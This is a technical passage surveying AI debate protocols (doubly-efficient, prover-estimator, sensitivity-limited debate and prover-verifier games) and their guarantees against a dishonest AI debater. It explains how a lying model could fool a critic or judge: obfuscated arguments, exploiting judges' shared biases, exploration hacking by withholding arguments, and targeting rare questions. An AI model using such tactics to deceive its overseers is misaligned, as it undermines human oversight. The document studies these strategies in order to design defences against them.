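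If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake in at least one step, and Bob can find it by redoing the steps in order. If every step is right, Bob has no mistake to point to. In a task of a million steps, Bob can identify the disputed step with a 20-bit number, and a person then has to answer only one question.

In general, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T, the work of doing the task alone. The judge's work grows as l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle, and the number of human judgements stays constant. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

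The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. This property, called statistical soundness in the study of interactive proofs, means the protocol needs no hardness assumption. An obfuscated argument fails in this protocol because Alice can't offer a claim like "this number has no prime factor below X" as a single step. She would have to show every division, and for a 617-digit number that record would be too long for anyone to write.

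People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. Alice now states a probability for each judgement, for example a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The two debaters then each contribute a random number to draw the answer, so neither can control it. If Bob disputes the 3/4, the judge asks many people and compares the share who find a clear flaw with 3/4.

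This version works only if small errors in the probabilities change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, for some modest K. When this condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. An average over many people meets the condition, but checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because one wrong answer reverses the result.

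The number of human judgements now grows with K² and still doesn't depend on T, but it can be far too large to be practical. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are seldom the best possible, and a version checked by computer uses different ones.

### The price of a complete argument

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the AI can write an argument that people could check in full, though they will check only one step. Some arguments would be too long. For example, a model may solve a problem quickly with a rule of thumb learned from an enormous amount of text, and to justify the rule it might have to go back through much of that text.

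Human judgement is also a computation, so one might expect human-sized steps to imitate whatever the AI does with only a polynomial slowdown. Even that slowdown can make the written argument impractically long. If an AI needs a billion steps and the human version needs the square of that number, the argument has 10^18 steps.

Nayebi (2025) objects in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that the restriction excludes many cases in which an AI has an efficient strategy but no human-checkable record of polynomial length exists. The objection is fair, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the same gap among their open problems. Nayebi's own framework, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree, isn't an efficient alternative, because the number of messages that suffices grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task, which is often exponential in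 the length of the task's description.

Nayebi also objects that the protocol requires the human oracle to be correct and unbiased. The random oracle allows for disagreement between people, but it doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. The protocol defines the right answer by what people would say, so in that case the "honest" debater would win by repeating their mistake.

Alice could shorten the argument by taking large steps and expanding only the one that Bob disputes. But this is recursive debate again, with the same problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a remedy based on trapdoors, which in cryptography are secrets that make a hard problem easy for whoever knows them. Suppose Alice claims to know that a large number has no factors in some range. Bob can multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about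 the product. Because he knows the factors, he can check the copy's answer and expose Alice if she is bluffing.

Like a cryptographic key, the trapdoor gives the honest critic a secret that the attacker lacks. But Bob has to produce problems that look like the ones in the debate and know their solutions, which is also hard for some problems. For certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly, producing even one solved example is infeasible.

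### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises a protocol that keeps the recursion but changes the critic's job. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The account below follows the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint.

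1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice is rewarded if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and penalised if it differs in the other direction.
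5. Alice picks one subclaim to debate next. Bob is held to the probability he has just given it, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one. Alice is paid for any error in Bob's probability if she named its direction correctly.

Alice gains whatever Bob loses. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70%. If Alice has said that 30% was too low, she gains on average 0.4 times the weight of that round. Bob therefore has to be consistent from one round to the next and agree with human judgement at the end.

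In ordinary recursive debate, Bob loses if he can't find the false subclaim. Here, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. Suppose she defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true.

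Alice may pick one claim and say that 90% is too low. If a person could judge the claim immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain would be zero. It would also be zero if she said "too high". Hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps her, because she can't find it either. Similarly, a code reviewer may judge from a program's structure that it probably has a bug and ask for more tests, without knowing which line is wrong.

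### Why honest arguments must be stable

A dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a true claim. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, and Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but the probability he gives each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. If each subclaim also depends on ten necessary subclaims, he can reduce the error to one point at the next level. By the time a person judges a subclaim, Alice has almost no error left to expose.

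To win, an honest Alice therefore needs an argument that prevents Bob from spreading a large error so thinly across subclaims. This condition is called ρ-stability. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors depend on one another.

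| How the subclaims support the main claim | ρ |
|---|---|
| All 10 subclaims must be true | 10 |
| A majority of 90 studies must find that a drug works, and 60 do | 4 |
| A majority of 5 pieces of evidence must hold up, and all 5 do | 5/3 |

In the drug example, 15 of the 60 favourable studies must be wrong before the majority disappears. If a random 15 are wrong, each of the 60 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the main claim is certainly wrong. The probability of error has grown by a factor of 4, which is the worst case.

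The protocol compensates for this by multiplying the rewards by ρ in each round. If Bob is off by ε on a claim and wants to stay consistent, he must be off by at least ε/ρ on some subclaim. An honest Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error, where each point of error is worth ρ times as much as before. Bob gains a little from a lie at the start but later loses at least ρ times that amount.

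By the completeness theorem, Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if she can find stable splits at all d levels for a given question and answer every subclaim correctly. This holds however much computing power Bob has.

The soundness theorem covers a dishonest Alice. For each of her strategies, there is a Bob with somewhat more computation who limits her average reward to

c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. This holds even if her arguments are unstable, so a lack of stability doesn't help a liar. But it can make an honest Alice lose, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an unstable false one.

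With five pieces of evidence at each of ten levels, ρ = 5/3 and an honest Alice earns at least 0.0036. An Alice who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.0033 plus η. Training must detect this difference, so η has to be well below 0.0004. In ordinary recursive debate, a Bob who picks subclaims at random would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 10 million debates. The corresponding number here, ρ^d, is about 165.

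### The error in the 2025 preprint

Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, which was in the definition of stability. The preprint limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version limits his errors in marginal probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is the chance that it is true when no other answers are known. Its conditional probability here is the chance that it is true given the answers to the earlier subclaims.

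Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are true, and all three are in fact true. Bob thinks there is a 1.5% chance that two of them, picked at random, are false, and that otherwise all three are true. His marginal error on each piece is then 1%, but his error on the main claim is 1.5%.

His conditional errors are much larger, because if the first piece is false, the second is false half the time. A limit of 1% on conditional errors would exclude this Bob and make the probability that the main claim is false at most about 0.03%, so the old definition makes the argument look 50 times as robust as it is. Bob can link his errors, and Alice can challenge only one subclaim at a time.

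The correction also affects how easily Alice can find stable arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence always yields a stable version of an argument. The proof used a majority-vote method that goes back to John von Neumann. The corrected paper no longer contains this result. Majority voting reduces independent errors, but linked errors can grow, as in the example.

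Older descriptions of the protocol use the definition that has since been replaced. Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, for instance, calls an argument stable if 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. With five pieces of evidence whose errors are linked, confidence in the main claim could drop to about 83%.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

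The main difficulty in the soundness proof is showing that a good Bob exists when nobody can solve the subclaims quickly. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob in steps.

1. Bob starts by treating all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely.
2. We look for a test, built from a few calls to Alice, whose average result differs by at least δ between the true answers and answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.
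3. If there is such a test, we shift Bob's probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, and look again.
4. If there is none, Bob is finished.

This process ends after at most a constant times 2^q/δ² corrections, by a standard theorem about gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections also used to train neural networks. The finished Bob applies the list of corrections, each of which calls Alice, so he is larger than she is, but only by a bounded factor.

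Alice can't profit from this Bob because her reward is one of the tests. To earn more than the initial reward, she must predict better than chance whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If no test can find a difference of δ, she gains less than 2δ on average in any round.

A good pseudorandom generator meets a similar condition, but cryptographers have to assume that such generators exist, because the tests may use far more computation than the generator. Bob needs no hardness assumption, because he can use more computation than the tests his probabilities have to pass.

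But the construction can't be carried out in practice, because each correction depends on the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The theorem therefore proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this gap as an open problem for its Alignment Project. AISI thinks the exponential-time step is probably necessary and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

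Even a Bob of the promised size may be expensive. The bound on his size is proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. With five subclaims at each of ten levels, q · 2^(3q) · d² is already about 16 million, before multiplying by n and dividing by the tiny η². The full tree of arguments has only about 10 million endpoints. At this size, Alice could write out the whole argument for less than the bound allows Bob.

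As trees get deeper, Bob's bound eventually becomes smaller than the full tree if the splits are stable enough that ρ² is less than q. This is because η must shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1) to detect dishonesty, so the bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full tree grows as q^d. The five pieces of evidence meet this condition, with ρ² about 2.8, but ten subclaims that must all be true do not. The drug example also meets it, with ρ² of 16 and 90 subclaims, but the factor 2^(3q) is then 2^270, so each split must also have few subclaims. The bound is only an upper limit, so a trained Bob might need much less computation.

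### An average guarantee against a fixed opponent

The guarantee holds only on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Bob's probabilities may be badly wrong for a particular question, as long as Alice can't use her tests to exploit his errors overall. After successful training, we could expect Alice to answer nearly all such questions correctly, but we couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

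An average-case guarantee works for a cipher because the defender picks the keys at random. It works less well for a trained model because users choose the questions, and an attacker would look for the rare ones that the model gets wrong.

The guarantee also depends on the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply to it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses a strategy that does best given how the follower will reply, and the follower makes that reply. Here Alice leads, because the proof can construct Bob's strategy only once hers is fixed. Each dishonest strategy for Alice loses to some strategy for Bob, but there may be no single strategy for Bob that beats all of them.

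In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly (more than 95% if ε = 1%). This result assumes that she has stable arguments, and can answer all their subclaims, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With five pieces of evidence at ten levels, this allows only about four exceptions in 100,000 questions.

Developers would have to imitate the order of the game during training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so she always faces a critic adapted to her current strategy. A later protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, gives a guarantee for each individual question and doesn't need this order.

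### A critic who must outspend the liar

A key holder uses exponentially less computation than an attacker who tries every key, but in prover-estimator debate, Bob needs more computation than a dishonest Alice to defend against her. The theorem limits how much more. The factor depends on the question length, number of subclaims, depth and η, but not on Alice's computing power, so if her computation doubles, Bob's has to double too.

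This improves on ordinary recursive debate, where an honest critic might need exponentially more computation than a liar. But the protocol has no security parameter that can be raised to make lying take more and more computation. Halving η quadruples the bound on Bob's work and leaves the bound on Alice's unchanged.

A protocol that leaves Bob at a bounded disadvantage may be acceptable in training, where the developer pays for both debaters and can give Bob the larger computing budget. It would be a poor defence against an outsider who can buy more computers than the defender.

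The debaters also need similar knowledge. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. He accepted that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The theorem assumes the debaters are similar by letting Bob call on Alice's abilities.

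### How much the result changes

Beth Barnes, who with Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated also ignores honest ones. In her view, the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 account, and the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title were a bit misleading.

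Barnes thought obfuscation might be manageable for two reasons. It might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have made too little use of independent lines of evidence. But she gave a likely counterexample. A model that learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation might have no compact argument for why its translation is right.

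Alternatively, a protocol might be able to recognise whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to tell which branch contains a flaw, if there is one. A mathematician can often quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is true, so a long proof with many necessary steps could still be trustworthy. Prover-estimator debate rejects such a proof as unstable, even when both debaters could find any error in it.

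Irving agreed. He wanted more debate experiments with people and more datasets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked whether the theorem should still change the minds of people who had thought a liar could win. Those people would learn from it that a critic of bounded size can keep a liar who hides her own errors from winning. But it does not resolve the main question for Barnes, who cared about recovering the honest arguments.

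Barnes read the 2025 definition of stability as requiring that errors not grow from subclaims to the main claim. The corrected definition allows them to grow by a factor of ρ, and every split into q subclaims is stable with ρ at most q. Proofs in which every step matters are therefore no longer strictly excluded, but with ρ = q the protocol has no advantage over searching the whole tree, so her objection still applies.

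### Assumptions that real debates may break

AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before offering evidence, and a wrong interpretation invalidates everything that follows. The 2025 theorems assumed that everyone, including Bob, knew the right answer at such steps, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI hopes that accidental mistakes do less damage than deliberate ones. If so, a weaker form of stability might be enough, but nobody has worked this out formally.

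Evidence that seems independent may come from a single source. An AI could offer five reasons to trust a result, all of which depend on the same faulty measurement, and a judge who counted them separately would be overconfident. Judges also tend to share biases and keep them over time, so asking more people doesn't average the biases out.

A dishonest Alice could exploit such biases because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. One commenter imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Bob could try to predict the biased answers, but these might contradict one another. Alice could then penalise him either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent.

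In his reply, Irving distinguished the protocol from the full evaluation it is meant to speed up. If people checked every branch of the argument and still reached a bad conclusion, a perfect shortcut would reach it too. His example was AI systems that do safety research, which several organisations plan to supervise with methods like debate. People like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, so judges may favour the same wrong answers every time.

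A debater might also withhold its best arguments during training so that they are never rewarded, which is known as exploration hacking. The equilibrium theorem assumes that Alice reaches a nearly optimal strategy, but a model that holds back might never reach one. Some questions also have no answer that the debaters can establish with stable arguments. AISI notes that the current theorems give no guarantee for problems without a perfect answer, and that the debate "could output anything". It proposes looking for a weaker guarantee, that Alice gives her honest best guess, but no one has yet settled on a definition of honesty that would make this provable.

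## Debate with limits on how sensitive an argument may be

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Bob needs more computation than a dishonest Alice, and his guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen removed both drawbacks with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice must say which of her subclaims are true, and Bob spot-checks them. Since spot checks rarely find a single hidden flaw, Bob also wins if he can show that a few errors would be enough to overturn Alice's argument. The attacker is again a dishonest Alice, and the defenders are Bob and the human judge.

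### The rules

Before the debate, the two sides agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim holds if most of its subclaims are true". They also agree on the number of levels, d, and on a limit on how sensitive an argument may be.

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits her current claim into q subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the combining rule doesn't turn these answers into her claim, she loses.
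3. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors in her answers. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until they have gone down d levels.
5. A person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's.

Suppose an AI has done a piece of social science, and Alice has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. She claims that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support the assumption, and she lists 66 that she says do. A paper counts only if it is correct and really supports the assumption. If Alice is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers count, so at least 17 of the 66 she listed do not. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and his chance of picking one that doesn't count is at least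 17/66, slightly more than 1/4. He can ignore the 33 papers she has conceded, because any mistake there would only strengthen her case.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, so obfuscation doesn't help a liar who needs at least 17 false answers.

Alice could try to use fewer false answers by claiming only 50 papers. One false answer would then be enough for her lie, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. But if the debaters have set the sensitivity limit at 4, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once.

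### Fractional block sensitivity

The protocol measures sensitivity by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, with the symbol ρ. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive set. We give each sensitive set B a weight w(B) of at least zero, and ρ is the largest possible total weight:

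ρ = max Σ w(B), where for every subclaim the sets that contain it weigh at most 1 together.

This is a linear program, meaning that the total and the limits are weighted sums. In the example, spreading the weight evenly over all sets of 17 supporting papers maximizes the total. Each paper belongs to 17/66 of these sets, so the total can reach 66/17, or about 3.9. With very many papers, a two-thirds share gives ρ = 4, the round figure used below.

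Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. In this dual, we give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and minimize the total weight, while requiring the weights in every sensitive set to sum to at least 1. The minimum is again ρ. Bob then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

The proof is short. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion, so the subclaims she answered falsely form a sensitive set. The weights in that set sum to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of its members with probability at least 1/ρ.

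The weights don't have to be equal. In an invented example, a conclusion is true if and only if Alice interpreted the question correctly and at least three of five pieces of evidence are sound. She claims that all six subclaims are true. The dual gives the interpretation a weight of 1 and each piece of evidence a weight of 1/3, so ρ is 8/3. Bob therefore challenges the interpretation with probability 3/8 and each piece of evidence with probability 1/8. If the conclusion is false, Alice must be lying about the interpretation or at least three pieces of evidence, so Bob catches her with probability at least 3/8.

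With 99 papers and a majority rule, ρ depends on how much support Alice claims.

| Papers said to support the assumption | Minimum number of false answers if there is no majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

Under a limit of 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. With 65, ρ is 65/16, just over 4.

Complexity theorists had studied this quantity for other reasons. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, relate it to other measures of a yes-or-no function and recount earlier proofs that it equals randomised certificate complexity up to a constant factor. Randomised certificate complexity is roughly the number of places a randomised verifier has to check in a claimed input. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that the quantity also equals the stability factor ρ of the earlier protocol,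 so the two protocols can handle the same arguments.

Bob's calculation can still be slow, because the dual has one condition for every sensitive set, and q subclaims can have almost 2^q such sets. He can count on solving it quickly only if q is small or the combining rule is simple, such as a majority vote.

### The cost of a whole debate

If Bob picks a false answer, Alice has to defend a false claim at the next level and faces the same risk again. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. After 293 runs, a liar has less than a 1% chance of having won them all. Doubling the number of runs reduces this to less than 0.01%.

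This guarantee holds for any strategy Alice uses and any amount of computing power she has. It doesn't depend on a hardness assumption, and Bob doesn't need more computing power than Alice.

The full tree of arguments has 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 endpoints, but 293 runs require only 293 human judgements. In each run, Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, which comes to about 87,000 answers across all runs, less than a tenth of the full tree. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but Alice would first have to write out the whole tree, so the new protocol takes less computation and more human time.

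The number of runs Bob needs grows quickly with the number of levels. With ten levels and the same ρ, he would need about 4.8 million runs for 99% confidence, each ending in a human judgement. This is a tiny fraction of the 99^10 endpoints, but still more judgements than anyone would pay for to settle one question. Training needs fewer runs, since a developer can reward the debaters after each one and doesn't have to be sure about every answer.

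### Gains over prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee covers every individual question. An attacker gains nothing by searching for rare questions, because Bob's chance of catching a lie has the same lower bound on all of them. The October protocol thus shows that an average-case analysis is unnecessary. In July 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same four researchers and two others, still stated the belief that one was needed.

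Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The earlier protocol had only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob adapts to a fixed Alice. Developers no longer have to keep retraining Bob against each new version of Alice, so the protocol's designers expect training to be more stable. For Bob, the claim that honesty is dominant is strictly true only of repeated debates. In a single run, if Bob knew where the lie was, he would do better going straight to it than picking at random. Over 293 runs, picking at random wins at least 99% of the time against any liar, so he has almost nothing to gain from another strategy.

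The designers also prove that their protocol is instance-optimal, meaning no other protocol of the same kind can do substantially better on any single question.

### A proved limit on the honest side

The proof of this treats Bob and the judge as a single checker with every advantage. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, may talk to Alice without limit, and may put m questions to human judgement. The proof compares two possible worlds.

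1. In one world, people's judgements support Alice's conclusion. The checker's questions fall on the endpoints of the tree with certain probabilities.
2. By the linear program, some sensitive set of endpoints is hard to hit. The chance that any of the m questions lands in it is at most m/ρ^d.
3. In the other world, people give the opposite answers on exactly this set and the same answers everywhere else. Alice's conclusion is now false.
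4. The checker can't distinguish the two worlds unless it asks about something in the set. Its probability of accepting the conclusion therefore differs between them by at most m/ρ^d.

A checker that is right 99% of the time in both worlds must accept with probability at least 99% in one and at most 1% in the other, so it needs at least 0.98 ρ^d questions. With 66 of 99 papers claimed at each of three levels, it needs at least 58, so the 293 runs above are at most about five times the minimum.

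The proof assumes a fixed tree with a different question at each endpoint. If the questions were all the same, one answer would settle them all, and a different argument for the same conclusion might have a lower ρ. The limit counts every judgement Bob predicts for himself as well as those a person makes, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge consults a person once but Bob may have to go through the whole tree.

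The proof needs no hardness assumption because it counts questions to a black box, and the answer to a question nobody has asked could be either yes or no. Nobody can prove that factoring is hard, because that would mean ruling out every method of computation, not just counting questions. A similar proof covers an attacker who can only guess keys, but real attackers also study the cipher's design.

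Human judgement may not be a black box either. A model that understood how people judge research might infer their opinion of 20 papers from their opinion of two. The designers think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the strongest results on interactive proofs would require, but they hope a smaller departure from the black-box model could help. In *How to Avoid Debate*, for instance, a verifier needs to ask only one question if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the prover has limited computing power, though few people would expect human opinions to follow such a polynomial.

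This lower bound is on the defenders' work, whereas a cipher's designer would want to prove one on the attacker's. Nothing in the theorem makes lying difficult, since Alice can mark 17 bad papers as good with almost no effort. A higher ρ helps her, because the honest side then has to ask more questions to catch her.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures a different quantity. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict under the best possible protocol. The transcript can be enormous, and both debaters have unlimited computing power.

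For example, the question may be whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. A judge working alone has to read every bit. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step, which here is a running tally of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Bob gives the position of a wrong entry as a 20-bit number. The judge reads this number, the disputed entry and the two values it depends on, a total of 23 bits.

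The same method works for any computation we can write as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With a different protocol, the judge needs to read at most d + 1 bits, where d is the circuit's depth, the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The debaters start at the output and take turns pointing to one of the current gate's two inputs until they reach a single bit of the question. This limit is lower for circuits with many gates but short chains.

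The judge can't manage with many fewer reads. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, he must be able to read any of them. The value of each bit he reads can send him to one of two positions next, so with ℓ reads he can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, and he needs at least log₂ n reads. Choosing positions at random saves him at most about three reads if he may be wrong a third of the time.

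The main theorem shows that, for every problem in PSPACE (the class that debate with unlimited debaters can decide), the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. In the 2018 protocol, the judge did a polynomial amount of work on the transcript. In the new protocol, Alice also writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to a wrong step in it. Conversely, any problem that can be decided with so few bits is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint for each input size.

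A million-bit question that depends on all its bits needs at least around 20 reads, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too generous in concluding that 20 is enough however complex the question is. For a problem whose circuit has n² gates, the guarantee is 43 reads. The number can be higher for harder problems, though it still grows remarkably slowly.

The results also link debate to one of the hardest open questions in complexity theory, which is how many gates particular problems require. If someone proved that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 reads, any circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, because log₂ s + 3 reads are always enough when a circuit has s gates. The best proven bound that the paper cites for such problems is about 5n. For a million-bit question, even a proof that the judge must read 26 bits instead of 20 would be a breakthrough.

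These savings depend on Bob always being able to find the wrong step. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, which is when obfuscated arguments become a problem. Alice also can't write out the judge's calculation if the judge is a person, or a large model whose workings nobody understands. And the measure counts every bit equally, although a single bit, such as whether a study is sound, may take a day to determine.

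### Sensitive arguments and valid proofs

The sensitivity limit assumes that an honest debater can usually do without highly sensitive arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this assumption by saying we should be "very suspicious" of an argument that depends closely on each piece of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step. This advice is sound for such arguments because small chances of error at each step add up.

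A valid mathematical proof is just as sensitive but doesn't deserve the same suspicion. Suppose a proof has 1,024 necessary steps and Alice repeatedly divides it in half. Each split has ρ = 2, so ρ^d is 1,024 after ten levels. Bob would need about 4,700 runs to be 99% sure of catching one false step, so reading the whole proof would take less work. Grouping the steps differently doesn't help. The running tally of a million bits is even more sensitive, but a judge can check it by reading 23 bits if Bob can find the mistake.

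So ρ measures how hard an argument is to check when Bob can only guess where its flaws are, not how doubtful the argument is. If a conclusion rests on a single subclaim, one error overturns it, yet ρ is only 1 because Bob has only one place to look. Like the earlier protocol, this one does not use any ability Bob has to recognise a false step, and its designers suggest looking for a protocol that does.

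Applying the limit at every level can also reject arguments that are easy to check. A one-level argument with ten necessary subclaims has ρ = 10, so a limit of 4 excludes it, though people could judge all ten. The same limit allows the three-level argument that takes 293 runs. Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the earlier protocol, wrote that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying. A limit on the product of the sensitivities over all levels would be closer to what Barnes describes.

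*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests treating proofs separately. The debaters would write mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and use debate for uncertain evidence. A computer could then check all 1,024 steps of the proof, making it a single reliable subclaim. The paper describes the neat division of every relevant problem into these two kinds as an optimistic hope. A long physics argument in ordinary language may not divide this way, because its steps can all be necessary but too informal for Lean.

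When the only honest argument is too sensitive, the rules can reward dishonesty. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice reports this truthfully, Bob objects and she always loses. If she claims 66, only 16 of her answers are false, and if she lies as sparingly at the lower levels, she might lose only about one run in 62. If she instead gives the wrong answer, claiming that 66 papers fail to support the assumption, she might lose about one run in 58. Hundreds of runs would expose either lie, but rewarding her on single runs would train her to exaggerate and would hardly distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

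## Prover-verifier games: when the checker is learned

Theorems about debate are possible because each protocol fixes in advance how the judge reaches a verdict. But nobody can write an algorithm that decides whether an argument in plain English is valid, or whether a program does what its user wanted. In a prover-verifier game, a neural network instead learns to check claims by playing against another network that learns to get its claims accepted. The attacker is a prover with a false claim, and the defender is the verifier, usually a smaller model that can't solve the problem alone.

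A proof of soundness covers every prover, but a learned verifier has been trained and tested against only some provers. Another prover, or the same one after more training, may find a false proof that the verifier accepts.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced these games. Each problem has a yes-or-no answer. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

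The outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first and on when the players see the problem. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders.

| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orders) | Honest proofs are the equilibrium |
| Both choose at once, then see the problem | Honest proofs are one equilibrium, but there are bad ones too |
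| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then both see the problem | The prover sends nothing useful |
| The verifier sees the problem before choosing (four orders) | The verifier just picks the right answer and checks nothing |

The prover shouldn't go first, because its best strategy would then be to send a meaningless message. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that the prover's loss on each problem is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits to sending a valid proof whenever one exists, the verifier learns to say "no" when the proof is missing, so on false claims p is close to 0 and the prover's loss is very large. If the prover instead commits to sending the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can do no better than p = 1/2, which gives the prover a loss of log 2, about 0.69. No strategy gives a lower average loss,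 because the verifier's best reply always has p averaging 1/2 and −log p is convex, so its average is lowest when p never varies.

A verifier that goes first can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover then gains nothing from sending noise, and its best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided the verifier has such a protocol available. Prover-estimator debate reverses the order, so Alice commits first and Bob adapts to her.

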